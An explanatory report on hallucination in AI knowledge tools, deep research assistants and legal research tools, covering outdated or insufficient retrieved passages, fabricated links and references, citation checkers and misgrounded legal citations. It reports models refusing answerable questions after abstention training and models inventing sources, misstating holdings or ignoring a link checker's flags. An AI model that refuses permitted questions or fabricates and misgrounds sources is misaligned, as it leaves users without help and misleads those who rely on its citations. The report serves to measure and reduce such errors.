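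Many companies would have to start with much more basic testing. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (2025) reports on interviews about company RAG systems, in which only two participants described automated evaluation using AI. Most relied mainly on personal experience to judge quality.

### Outputs and claims

EY's limits are on errors per output, not per claim, and confusing the two can cause serious mistakes. Suppose an average audit memo contains 20 claims. A reviewer checks 3,000 claims, finds no errors and concludes that the tool meets the limit of 1 per 1,000. But those claims came from only 150 memos, so as many as 20 per 1,000 memos could still contain an error, which is 20 times the limit.

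The unit also affects which limit is strictest. If a consulting report contains 200 claims, a limit of 10 unsupported claims per 1,000 reports allows one in 20,000 claims to be unsupported. If a tax answer contains five claims, a limit of 5 per 1,000 answers allows one in 1,000. The consulting limit would then be 20 times as strict as the tax limit per claim, even though it allows twice as many unsupported claims per output.

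Errors also cluster within outputs. If one memo out of 3,000 contains 12 unsupported claims and the rest contain none, the tool has 4 unsupported claims per 1,000 outputs and fails the audit limit, even though only 0.33 outputs per 1,000 contain any error. The 3/*n* rule applies to the share of outputs with at least one error, so a limit should use that measure. The company can separately report the number of unsupported claims in each output with errors, since a memo with 12 is worse than a memo with one.

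### Superseded documents and conflicting versions

Companies constantly revise their internal documents, and old versions often stay in the search index. Searching by meaning does little to separate old versions from current ones. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the documentation for PyTorch, a software library. One component gained a setting called "bias" in version 2.1. When a user asked for the setting's default value in version 2.0, an ordinary RAG search ranked the 2.0 page last of seven, because the later pages discuss the setting and the 2.0 page doesn't. A model that reads the top results will give a default value for a setting that version 2.0 doesn't have.

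Stuhlmann and colleagues labeled every passage with its document and version, identified the version each question was about, and searched only that version. This raised accuracy by 21 to 47 percentage points. Most of their questions depend on versions, so an ordinary internal tool would probably gain less. A plain filter did about as well as storing versions in a more complicated graph (85.5% against 86.1%), so a company can get much of the benefit by adding a version field to its index.

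A filter isn't enough to answer a question such as "When did the hotel allowance go up?" if each version of the policy gives only the current amount, because the answer requires comparing two versions. The full VersionRAG system compares consecutive versions in advance and stores the changes as searchable text, which added another 21 to 36 points on questions of this kind.

A document can also override an older one without being a new version of it. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of a drug approval that a later recall overrides. Someone who asks whether the approval is still valid gets the approval document, because the recall notice uses different words. In a collection of 2,300 software documents, the note announcing a security fix ranked 420th for a question about the flaw, so the system answered that the flaw was still open. To prevent this, the index has to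 record which documents override which.

DeepKnown, a commercial tool for staff at Chinese public service counters, removes passages that are out of date or don't apply to the question before it ranks the rest. It relies on details that a model extracts when each document enters the index, and that people then review: the issuer, dates, region, the people the document applies to and any document it replaces. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepKnown scored 97.7 and a hosted Google search service scored 88.1 in a test with 200 questions and about 73,000 documents.

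Wang and colleagues work for the company that sells DeepKnown. The two systems also used different models and search methods, so the filters may not explain the whole gap. Every question had a source document, so the test doesn't show what DeepKnown does when there is none. A strict filter can hide the correct document because of one wrong date. DeepKnown therefore excludes a document only when the system's confidence in the extracted details is high, and otherwise ranks the document lower.

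A model can give an outdated answer even when it has the right document. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) describes a question about the legal basis for customs rules in May 2024. The correct answer was a 2023 act. A DeepSeek model had the relevant document in its input but still named the 1969 act that the new one had replaced. A simple rule could catch this error by checking every law or policy named in an answer against a list of superseded ones.

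### Passages that are related but insufficient

A search engine returns its best matches even when none of them answers the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) defines a passage as sufficient only if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. Its example is a question asking for the laboratory whose room 404 supposedly gave the "404 Page Not Found" error its name. A passage explaining what a 404 error means is highly relevant but insufficient, because it doesn't mention the laboratory.

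This example draws on a Google study, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). People first labeled the passages in 115 question-passage pairs as sufficient or insufficient to answer the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one example, matched 93% of their labels. Joren and colleagues then used Gemini to label about 1,450 questions from three public datasets and compared how different models answered them.

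Adding passages made the models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that fall is desirable, since many of the passages contained the answer. But Gemma, a smaller model, answered 66.1% of questions wrongly when the passages were insufficient, compared with 10.2% when it had no passages. Related text seems to make a model more likely to guess.

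One remedy is to test the passages before answering and abstain if they are insufficient. Joren and colleagues warn that this would also block correct answers, because the leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient passages, probably in most cases because they had learned the answer in training. They instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence, which raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10%. Simple abstention makes more sense for an internal tool, because a model can't have learned a company's unpublished travel policy from public training data, and EY's source rule would block an unsourced answer even if it were right.

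These models date from 2024, but newer studies find the same problem. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents didn't contain the answer. The models still answered between 40% and 99% of the questions for which the documents gave insufficient evidence, and some refused more than a quarter of the questions they could have answered.

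Chen, Hua and Xiao built a test of whether retrieved passages are sufficient to answer a question, which takes about 37 milliseconds and runs before the model writes anything. It combines whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and a small language model's rating of whether the passages are sufficient together. Given a sufficient and an insufficient set of passages, the test ranked the sufficient set higher 84% of the time, compared with 78% for a leading commercial model. An internal tool could use it to decide whether to search again, but a test that gets about one pair in six wrong can't enforce a limit of 1 error per 1,000 outputs.

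Instructions can work much better when the gap is obvious. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave models short reference texts and asked three-part questions, some parts of which the texts didn't cover. Without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the missing parts. Adding one sentence that told it to answer only from the text and point out any gaps cut this to zero. The pilot had only 30 cases, and the texts were much tidier than a typical company's search results.

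The remaining errors were subtler. Models often overstated what the text said, for example by turning "most programmes require 6.5" into "the required score is 6.5". In tax advice, dropping a "most" or a "usually" could be expensive.

The measured rate of such errors also depends heavily on which model judges the answers. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, 2% of the parts that the text covered had an unsupported addition, compared with 17% when Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same answers. A company that sets a limit on unsupported claims therefore has to define them precisely, including whether leaving out a word like "most" counts, and use the same judge when comparing results over time.

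A sufficiency test also doesn't replace validity dates. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, a passage can be sufficient and still contain a wrong answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested this by replacing the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. Telling small models to abstain didn't solve the problem. An outdated policy is misleading in the same way, because its answer is clear but out of date. The software should remove outdated documents before testing whether the rest are sufficient.

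### When the document doesn't exist

Sometimes the index doesn't contain the answer, perhaps because nobody has added last week's announcement. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) recreated this situation in *DeclineCraft*, using the video game Minecraft. They gave 27 models access to a March 2025 copy of the game's wiki, then asked 300 questions about features that the wiki documented only later and 700 that the copy could answer.

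On average, models responded that they lacked the answer to 17.1% of the unanswerable questions when they had no documents and 56.4% when they had five retrieved passages. When models could search up to two more times, the figure fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed. Extra searches return more related text, which can lead a model to guess. Neither larger nor newer models were significantly better at reporting that they lacked an answer.

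Many of the other responses denied that the new feature existed. Asked about copper horse armor, one model replied that it was "not a recognized item" and would give no protection. An internal tool could similarly tell an employee that a new allowance doesn't exist. A safer reply is that the tool found nothing about the allowance in documents up to a given date.

Searching again helps when the answer is spread over several documents. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* gives the example of someone asking for the specifications of a server used in a project. The project documents contain only the server's ID, so the software has to look up that ID in another database. Google's product keeps searching until it has sufficient context. Thakur and colleagues' results suggest that such a tool also needs a limit on the number of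 searches, after which it abstains.

Training a model to abstain can also make it refuse questions it could answer. After such training, one small model admitted ignorance on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7%, but attempted only 43.6% of answerable ones. Employees would probably stop using a tool that refused more than half the questions it could answer. A company should therefore limit unnecessary refusals as well as unsupported claims. Otherwise, a tool could meet the limit on unsupported claims by answering hardly any questions.

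### Whether employees notice errors

Employees can catch more errors than customers, but they often consult a knowledge tool because they don't know the answer. EY's *AI hallucinaties Risico* argues that a slightly altered percentage or a wrongly paraphrased contract clause is more dangerous than a fictional company, which is easier to spot.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether people catch such errors. It distinguishes between suspecting that an answer is wrong, checking it, and relying on it anyway. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few measured suspicion or checking directly. Studies of organizations' own tools were rare, so most of the evidence comes from similar tasks such as AI-assisted search.

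General warnings that AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. Source citations reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because they made checking easier. Explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. An internal tool should therefore link to the exact source passage, as Bloomberg's does, rather than add a paragraph of reasoning.

Professional expertise offers only limited protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), professional tutors and members of the public made decisions about tutoring with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and the public 75.5% of the time. People who saw no suggestions made fewer mistakes on the same questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) similarly found that seeing a model's two best answers helped people considerably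 when the model was right but made no meaningful difference when it was wrong.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a more encouraging finding, that quiz teams working with AI were talked out of a correct answer only 1.7% of the time. But those teams had already reached their own answer, unlike an employee looking up an unfamiliar rule.

The way a tool presents its work may help users catch errors. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants judged AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. Those who saw the plan's assumptions judged most accurately, while those who got "what if" questions did worst, even worse than those who got no help. A knowledge tool could show its assumptions in one line, such as "This answer uses the March 2026 travel policy and assumes you work in the UK." An employee in Germany would then see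 that the answer assumes the wrong country, without having to know the policy.

A company can't use employees' reports to show that a tool meets its limit. If a tax tool makes 20 unsupported claims per 1,000 outputs and employees report a fifth of them, the company counts 4 and believes the tool is within EY's limit of 5. EY's 12-hour deadline for reviewing flagged outputs doesn't help with the other 16, which nobody flagged. To find those, the company has to check a random sample of the outputs that employees accepted, just as it would to find errors that an automatic detector missed.

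## Deep research assistants: checking that cited sources exist

Unlike internal knowledge tools, which search documents that a company has chosen, a deep research assistant searches the open web, often for several minutes, and writes a long report with citations. Google and OpenAI both offer one. People who request these reports often don't know the subject well, and few will open a hundred links to check that the sources exist.

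The assistant first splits the question into parts and writes search queries. It opens some of the results, takes notes, works out what is missing and searches again. When it has enough material, it writes the report and attaches links or full references to its statements.

A false reference can enter an assistant's report at several points. The search engine may list a page that has since disappeared. A page may cite an article that doesn't exist, and the assistant may copy the reference without looking for the article. While writing, the model may add a source that it memorized only partly in training, or piece together a web address from parts of others. If a news site puts the year and headline in its addresses, a model can compose a convincing address for an article that doesn't exist. Such a reference is a hallucination even if the statement it is cited for is true.

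### Links that never existed

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how often commercial systems cite web pages that never existed. They extracted about 23,000 links from ten systems' answers to 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Two were deep research agents, and the other eight were models that ran a single search.

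Software tried to open each link. A link can fail because the page has gone offline or because the model made up the address. To tell these apart, the software looked for each failed link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. Rao and colleagues counted the link as hallucinated if the archive had no copy from any date, since a copy would show that the page had once existed.

| System | Links per question | Links that failed | Hallucinated links |
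|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 113 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o search | 4 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o mini search | 4 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 16 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 24 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 41 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 17 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
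| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 6 | 7.8% | 3.0% |

Reports from Google's agent therefore contained about 15 hallucinated links on average, and reports from OpenAI's agent contained one or two. All these systems date from 2025 or earlier, so current assistants may do better.

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents hallucinate a larger share of their links than models that run one search (10.7% against 4.8%). But nearly three quarters of the agents' links came from Google's product, and OpenAI's agent did better than the average for single-search models, so the difference mostly reflects one product. Rao and colleagues could not inspect either system, but they suspect that long research leads a model to blend addresses from several pages, and that OpenAI's agent may avoid this by citing only pages it has opened.

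None of the roughly 110 failed links from the four GPT models in the table had an archived copy, which suggests that those links didn't come from search results. About two thirds of the failed links from OpenAI's agent had an archived copy. A fresher search index would fix links to pages that have gone offline, but it wouldn't stop a model from making links up.

The archive test counts a dead page as hallucinated if nobody archived it, and the archive lacks many real pages. Some of the true rates could therefore be lower than the reported ones, even though Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds.

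A checker can also mistake a working page for a dead one, because many academic publishers block automated visits. In a second test of 168,000 links, up to 17% of a model's links returned an "access denied" code. Rao and colleagues opened 600 unclear links in a full browser and found that 89% led to working sites, although many were behind a paywall or blocked the visit. A checker that treated every failed request as a hallucination would flag many real journal articles.

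### Letting the model correct its links

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a link checker called urlhealth, which runs the same two tests in 83 lines of code. The models answered 435 questions and could use it to check and replace their links before finishing. The share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

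The checker could not classify another 10% to 20% of the links. If about 11% of those were dead, as in the browser test, the true failure rates would be 1 to 2 percentage points higher. The improvement would still be large, and it takes very little computing.

How well this works depends on the model acting on the results, though. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had already flagged, in some cases for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links failed. An operator can avoid this by having ordinary code remove failed links instead of relying on the model.

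Code can also compare each link with the trace, which lists the pages the assistant opened. Yelp's chatbot uses a similar rule, accepting only links to articles it has retrieved. Comparing links with the trace catches made-up addresses without consulting an archive, as well as links to real pages that the assistant never opened. The operator still needs to test whether each page opens for the reader.

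Neither check shows whether a page supports the sentence that cites it. A model told to replace a dead link may choose any working page on the same subject, a problem that matters most in legal research.

### Checking a reference step by step

Reports also cite articles and books by title, author, venue (the journal or conference) and year. Checking such a reference takes four steps.

**Parsing** splits the reference into fields, and errors at this step cause many false alarms. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdraws an earlier estimate that 17% of the references in a set of AI survey papers could not be traced, because the software had misread references in PDF files. A garbled title looks the same as an invented one because neither appears in any database. A research assistant can avoid most of these errors by storing each reference as separate fields from the start.

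**Look up.** The software searches for the work in databases such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. No database is complete, so the rule for combining their results matters a great deal. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, searched three databases for the titles of 1,119 real and hallucinated references:

| Flag a reference if | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| any database lacks it | 84% | 73% |
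| most databases lack it | 42% | 20% |
| all three lack it | 25% | 5% |

Gaps in the databases are enough to explain the false alarms. If each database lacked 35% of the real papers, independently of the others, 73% of the papers would be missing from at least one database, but only 4% would be missing from all three. Recall falls under the strictest rule because many of the hallucinated references combine a real title with the wrong authors or venue, and the search finds the title.

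The software also has to distinguish a search that finds no record from a search that fails. During these tests, Semantic Scholar rejected every request made with the team's access key. A checker that treats such an error as a missing paper will flag real papers whenever a database is down.

**Compare.** If there is a record, the software compares its fields with those of the reference. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, write the strict version of this test as a product:

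score = title × authors × identifier × venue × year

Each field counts as 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't, so one mismatch makes the score zero. This wrongly flags real papers. For example, Rao and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both cite a paper called *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, but in different versions:

| Field | Rao and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Exact match? |
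|---|---|---|---|
| Title | same | same | yes |
| Last author | Adam Tauman Kalai | Adam Kalai | no |
| Identifier | preprint number | publisher's identifier | no |
| Venue | arXiv, a preprint server | EACL, a conference | no |
| Year | 2024 | 2024 | yes |

Both references are correct, but a checker that found only the conference record would give the preprint reference a score of zero. Small error rates also add up across fields. If each of five fields in a correct reference had an independent 97% chance of matching, 14% of correct references would fail.

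Shi and colleagues therefore require a strict match only for the title. They allow different forms of an author's name, and differences in venue and year between a preprint and its published version. The drawback is that a reference with a slightly wrong year can pass.

**Decide.** A single "fake" label is too crude, because the right response depends on what the lookup found:

| Result | Response |
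|---|---|
| Record found, details agree | Keep the reference |
| Record found, details differ | Confirm that it is the same work, then copy the details from the record |
| Every database replied, none has a record | Search the web; if nothing turns up, remove the reference |
| A database did not reply | Try again later |

If the software removes a reference, the assistant should find another source for the statement that relied on it or delete the statement too. Deleting only the reference leaves an unsupported statement that looks less suspicious than before.

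### How well the checkers work

HALLMARK, a benchmark for comparing such checkers, contains 2,526 references, of which 1,036 are real. The rest contain errors of 14 kinds, from placeholder author names to a title that differs from a real one by a word or two. The table shows results for some checkers, with the precision each would have if 2% of references were hallucinated.

| Checker | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision at 2% |
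|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup of the publisher's identifier only | 22% | 4% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with databases | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% |
| bibtex-updater | 82% | 5% | 25% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 35% |

The results for the first five models or lookups without bibtex-updater show that recall alone reveals little about how well a checker works. DeepSeek-V3.2 catches as many hallucinated references as Claude Opus 4.7, but a reviewer would have to read nearly 40 of its flags to find one real error. Giving GPT-5.1 access to databases raised its recall but also its false alarm rate, because it tended to flag any reference missing from even one database.

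The program bibtex-updater uses rules instead of a language model. It searches several databases for records of each cited source and checks whether the citation's details contradict those records. In the last row, it classifies the clear cases itself and passes the uncertain ones, about a fifth of the total, to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, so they treat the results in the last two rows as an upper limit. On a separate set of references that ChatGPT had actually produced, bibtex-updater still had 93% recall and an 8% false alarm rate. References from the newer of two ChatGPT models were harder to check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 94% of the bad references from GPT-3.5 but only 58% of those from GPT-4. GPT-4 invented fewer papers and more often got details of real ones wrong, so checkers will probably need to rely more on comparing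 fields as assistants improve.

Models that check references from memory also tend to wrongly flag papers published after their training data ends. GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose from 41% to 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025. This is a serious weakness in a research assistant because people often use one to find recent work. Results can also change without notice, even under the same model name. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7% of real references in May 2026 and 15% in September.

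Kim and colleagues recommend different checkers for different situations. A conference with thousands of papers and few reviewers needs a low false alarm rate. Someone checking a draft before submission can accept more false alarms in return for higher recall, especially if many of the references may be wrong. High recall also makes sense when missing a fabrication would have serious consequences, or when people will review the flags anyway.

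CiteAudit is both a benchmark and a checker. The checker extracts the fields of each reference from a PDF, compares the reference with ones it has already verified, searches the web, and searches scholarly databases only if the web search is inconclusive. A language model then compares the fields. Shi and colleagues tested the checker on 6,086 references, including 2,500 fakes mostly made by altering real ones, and on 3,356 references from real manuscripts, including 467 with natural errors. Each cell gives recall, then the false alarm rate.

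| Checker | Generated errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91%, 0% | 78%, 48% |
| GPTZero | 72%, 17% | 72%, 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99%, 94% | 75%, 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75%, 14% | 75%, 14% |
| CiteAudit | 97%, 4% | 95%, 5% |

Shi and colleagues argue that the generated errors resemble natural ones because GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught the same share of both. But that comparison covers only fake references, and GPTZero's false alarm rate on real ones nearly tripled between the two tests. GPT-5.2's rose from zero to 48%, so the first test alone would have made it look like an excellent checker.

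CiteAudit's own results were much better, but one of its shortcuts is risky. It accepts a reference without searching for it if the reference's embedding is similar enough to that of one it has already verified. A fake that differs from a verified reference by one author or one title word might pass, much as a wrong deadline could pass DoorDash's similarity test.

### Hallucinated references in published papers

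Many false references get past authors, reviewers and editors. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. After cleaning up the titles, they still could not match about 1.5% of the references to a record, so they searched for those on Google Scholar. Some references in papers from long before ChatGPT also failed to match, because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they counted only the excess over that earlier rate as hallucinations.

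By August 2025, the excess was 0.2% to 0.4% of references in three of the collections and 1.9% in SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science, law and the humanities. Assuming the trend continued through December, Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. Most affected papers had only a few hallucinated references among many real ones, so a reader who checked a handful would probably have found nothing wrong.

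This method estimates a total without identifying which references are false. According to *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), such large audits give only broad estimates unless people check the references by hand. A *Lancet* study described in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) counted individual cases and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice that number in the same repository, PubMed Central, for August 2025 alone. The *Lancet* study verified only references that had an identifier, and its validation did not measure how many fabrications it missed. These limits may explain part of the gap. Both studies found a steep rise. In the *Lancet* study, the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

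Existing review does not stop most hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. In a sample of biology preprints, 85% of the hallucinated references were still there when a journal published the paper.

False references can also add false entries to the databases that checkers rely on. Google Scholar, for example, creates entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title if several papers cited it, so a hallucinated reference that several authors had copied would have passed. A stricter checker would look for evidence of the work itself, such as a publisher's page or the full text.

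AI researchers' own papers also contain hallucinated references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found them in nearly 300 papers from three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, most of them from 2025. GPTZero found them in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Goldman (2026) put the number of hallucinated citations at more than 100.

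Searching for these automatically would have produced far more false alarms than real cases. If the NeurIPS papers had 50 references each, a checker with a 5% false alarm rate would have flagged about 12,000 valid references. Reviewing those at two minutes each would have taken 400 hours. The 2% rate that Kim and colleagues assume is therefore generous for a conference.

ICLR, another large AI conference, ran such a screen on its 2026 submissions. ICLR (2025) had warned that hallucinated references violated its code of ethics and that it would reject papers containing them. The screening software looked up references in databases and on the web. ICLR (2026) reported that it had "a significant false positive rate." For example, the software flagged references to papers whose foreign-language titles the authors had translated into English. Senior reviewers went through the flags, and then the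 conference's chairs checked every one by hand. At least three people looked at each flagged paper, and authors could appeal a rejection.

This effort is justified because a false alarm could lose an innocent author a publication. Late checks can also cause problems for authors. ACL, one of the conferences in Sakai and colleagues' study, rejected papers for hallucinated references after the papers had passed peer review, when some authors might already have made travel plans.

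### KPMG's report on AI agents

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a report on customer experience and AI agents. GPTZero examined its 45 citations and published the results in June 2026. Only five accurately pointed to real sources, according to Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI by Using AI*. Another 28 matched a real source but had a paraphrased title or false details, and 12 were too vague or flawed to identify.

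The report also described how several organizations used AI. UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all said the claims about them were untrue or misleading, and KPMG withdrew the report, as The Next Web reported. KPMG told The Register that it took accuracy seriously and was reviewing how the report came to be published, according to The Executive Brief. It added that it expects staff to follow its guidelines on using AI, which include having a person validate content and verify sources. Nobody has confirmed which AI system, if any, KPMG's staff used, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes.

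An existence check with lenient matching might have passed 33 of the 45 citations, because those 33 were based on real sources. Comparing titles and other details would have flagged most of the 28 flawed ones. Even a fairly noisy checker would have been useful. One with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about two of 45 sound references, so dozens of flags would have been a clear reason to stop publication. But the check would not have tested the claims about UBS or the health service.

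The Decoder reported that Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, warned of "secondary hallucinations." People and AI systems trust reports from large consulting firms and repeat what is in them. A research assistant that found KPMG's report could have cited it accurately, with a working link, and still passed on a false claim.

### Checking before delivery

A deep research assistant can check its references before anyone reads the report, because a short delay hardly matters to a user who has already waited several minutes. CiteAudit takes about 11 seconds to check ten references, or around two minutes for the 113 links in an average report from Google's agent. A person who spent two minutes on each link would need nearly four hours. Checking 113 references with Claude Opus 4.7 would cost about 57 cents by Kim and colleagues' estimate, and bibtex-updater costs almost nothing to run.

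Whether a cited source exists is also an unusually objective question. People will seldom disagree about it, whereas they may disagree about whether a refund policy supports an answer. They may also disagree about whether citing a real article with the wrong year is a hallucination, but an assistant can avoid that dispute by correcting the year.

A check's flags are also more likely to be correct when more references are wrong. At the 0.39% rate Zhao and colleagues found on arXiv, about 6% of bibtex-updater's flags would be correct. If 5% of an assistant's references were hallucinated, 46% of the flags would be correct. False alarms matter less here than at a conference because no author is being accused. The software can search again under another spelling or look for a different source without involving a person.

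Some references will remain uncertain, such as an old book that no database lists or a report behind a paywall. The assistant can mark these as unverified so that readers know which ones to look up.

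## Legal research tools: checking that a real source supports the answer

Legal research tools answer lawyers' questions from databases of statutes, regulations and court decisions. Because they search real documents, most of the cases they cite exist and will pass an existence check, but a cited case may still not support the answer. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, call this misgrounding. In their example, an answer correctly states that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

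A lawyer can discover that a case is invented by looking it up, but a misgrounded citation leads to a real decision, which the lawyer has to read to notice the problem. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary of the same research, suggests that misgrounding may be "even more pernicious than the outright invention of legal cases."

### A real case that decided the opposite

Someone convicted of fraud in the US may have to repay what the victim lost, minus any part of the property that the victim has got back. Magesh and colleagues received an answer from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research stating that a lender who takes the collateral for a fraudulent loan, such as a house, has got back "any part" of the loan money. The answer attributed this rule to the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*.

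An existence check would look for a case of that name from 2014, in volume 572 of the Supreme Court's official reports at page 639. Every detail matches, so the citation passes.

A support check would compare the claim with the decision. The Court held on page 642 that the phrase refers to "the property the banks lost", not the collateral. The claim fails because the Court decided the opposite. A lawyer who repeated it in court would give the other side a case to use against the client.

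### The Stanford study

In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three legal tools: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. All three used RAG, but Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, while the other two searched cases and statutes. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4 without giving it any documents.

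The researchers registered the questions before running the test, so they couldn't choose ones they already knew the tools would get wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams. Another 70 depended on place or time, such as whether a court had overturned a case, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

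The researchers graded the answers by hand, first for correctness and then for whether the cited sources supported them. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or misgrounded, meaning that the cited sources did not support it. They counted it as incomplete if the tool refused to answer, or answered correctly without citing a source. Another grader independently graded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade on 41, so even people with legal training sometimes disagree about how to grade an answer.

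| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). All three legal tools hallucinated less often. But Ask Practical Law AI looks much worse in the last column than its 17% rate suggests, because it matched Lexis+ AI's rate mainly by giving few complete answers.

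With 202 questions, the true rate on similar questions could plausibly be 12% to 23% for Lexis+ AI and 27% to 40% for Westlaw, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219, which left more room for mistakes. If Lexis+ AI made errors at a constant rate per word, lengthening its complete answers to 350 words would raise the share with an error from 21% to about 31%. That is still well below Westlaw's 44%, so length probably explains only part of the difference.

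The tools also failed for different reasons. About 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations involved a failure to find the right sources, and 28% involved a reasoning error. For Westlaw's tool, the figures were 20% and 61%. (One hallucination can have several causes.) A check that compares an answer with the retrieved passages, like Datadog's, would therefore have suited Westlaw's tool better, because it often found useful text but misread it. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine," Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term, and an answer can agree with such a source and still be wrong.

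### What the vendors objected to

The first version of the study covered only Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters responded that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching cases and statutes, and that AI-Assisted Research was the right tool for that (Artificial Lawyer, *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, 2024). Stanford replied that the company had denied its requests for access to AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters then provided access, and AI-Assisted Research hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

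Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, then wrote for Thomson Reuters that the company's own tests showed about 90% accuracy. Two lawyers had graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer had settled disagreements. Dahn thought the Stanford results might be worse because the study included types of question that Westlaw's customers rarely or never ask.

Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the error rate on typical questions, which only the vendors could know. They were testing the claim that RAG had solved hallucination, and they chose difficult questions because lawyers most need research for those. They also found hallucinations in every category of question, including general research.

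Dahn has a point, because a firm that asks easier questions should see fewer errors. But the company's post gives neither the test questions nor a definition of accuracy, so an outsider can't tell how much of the gap between 42% and 90% comes from easier questions and how much from more lenient grading. Even at 90%, a lawyer who asks ten questions a day would get about one inaccurate answer each day.

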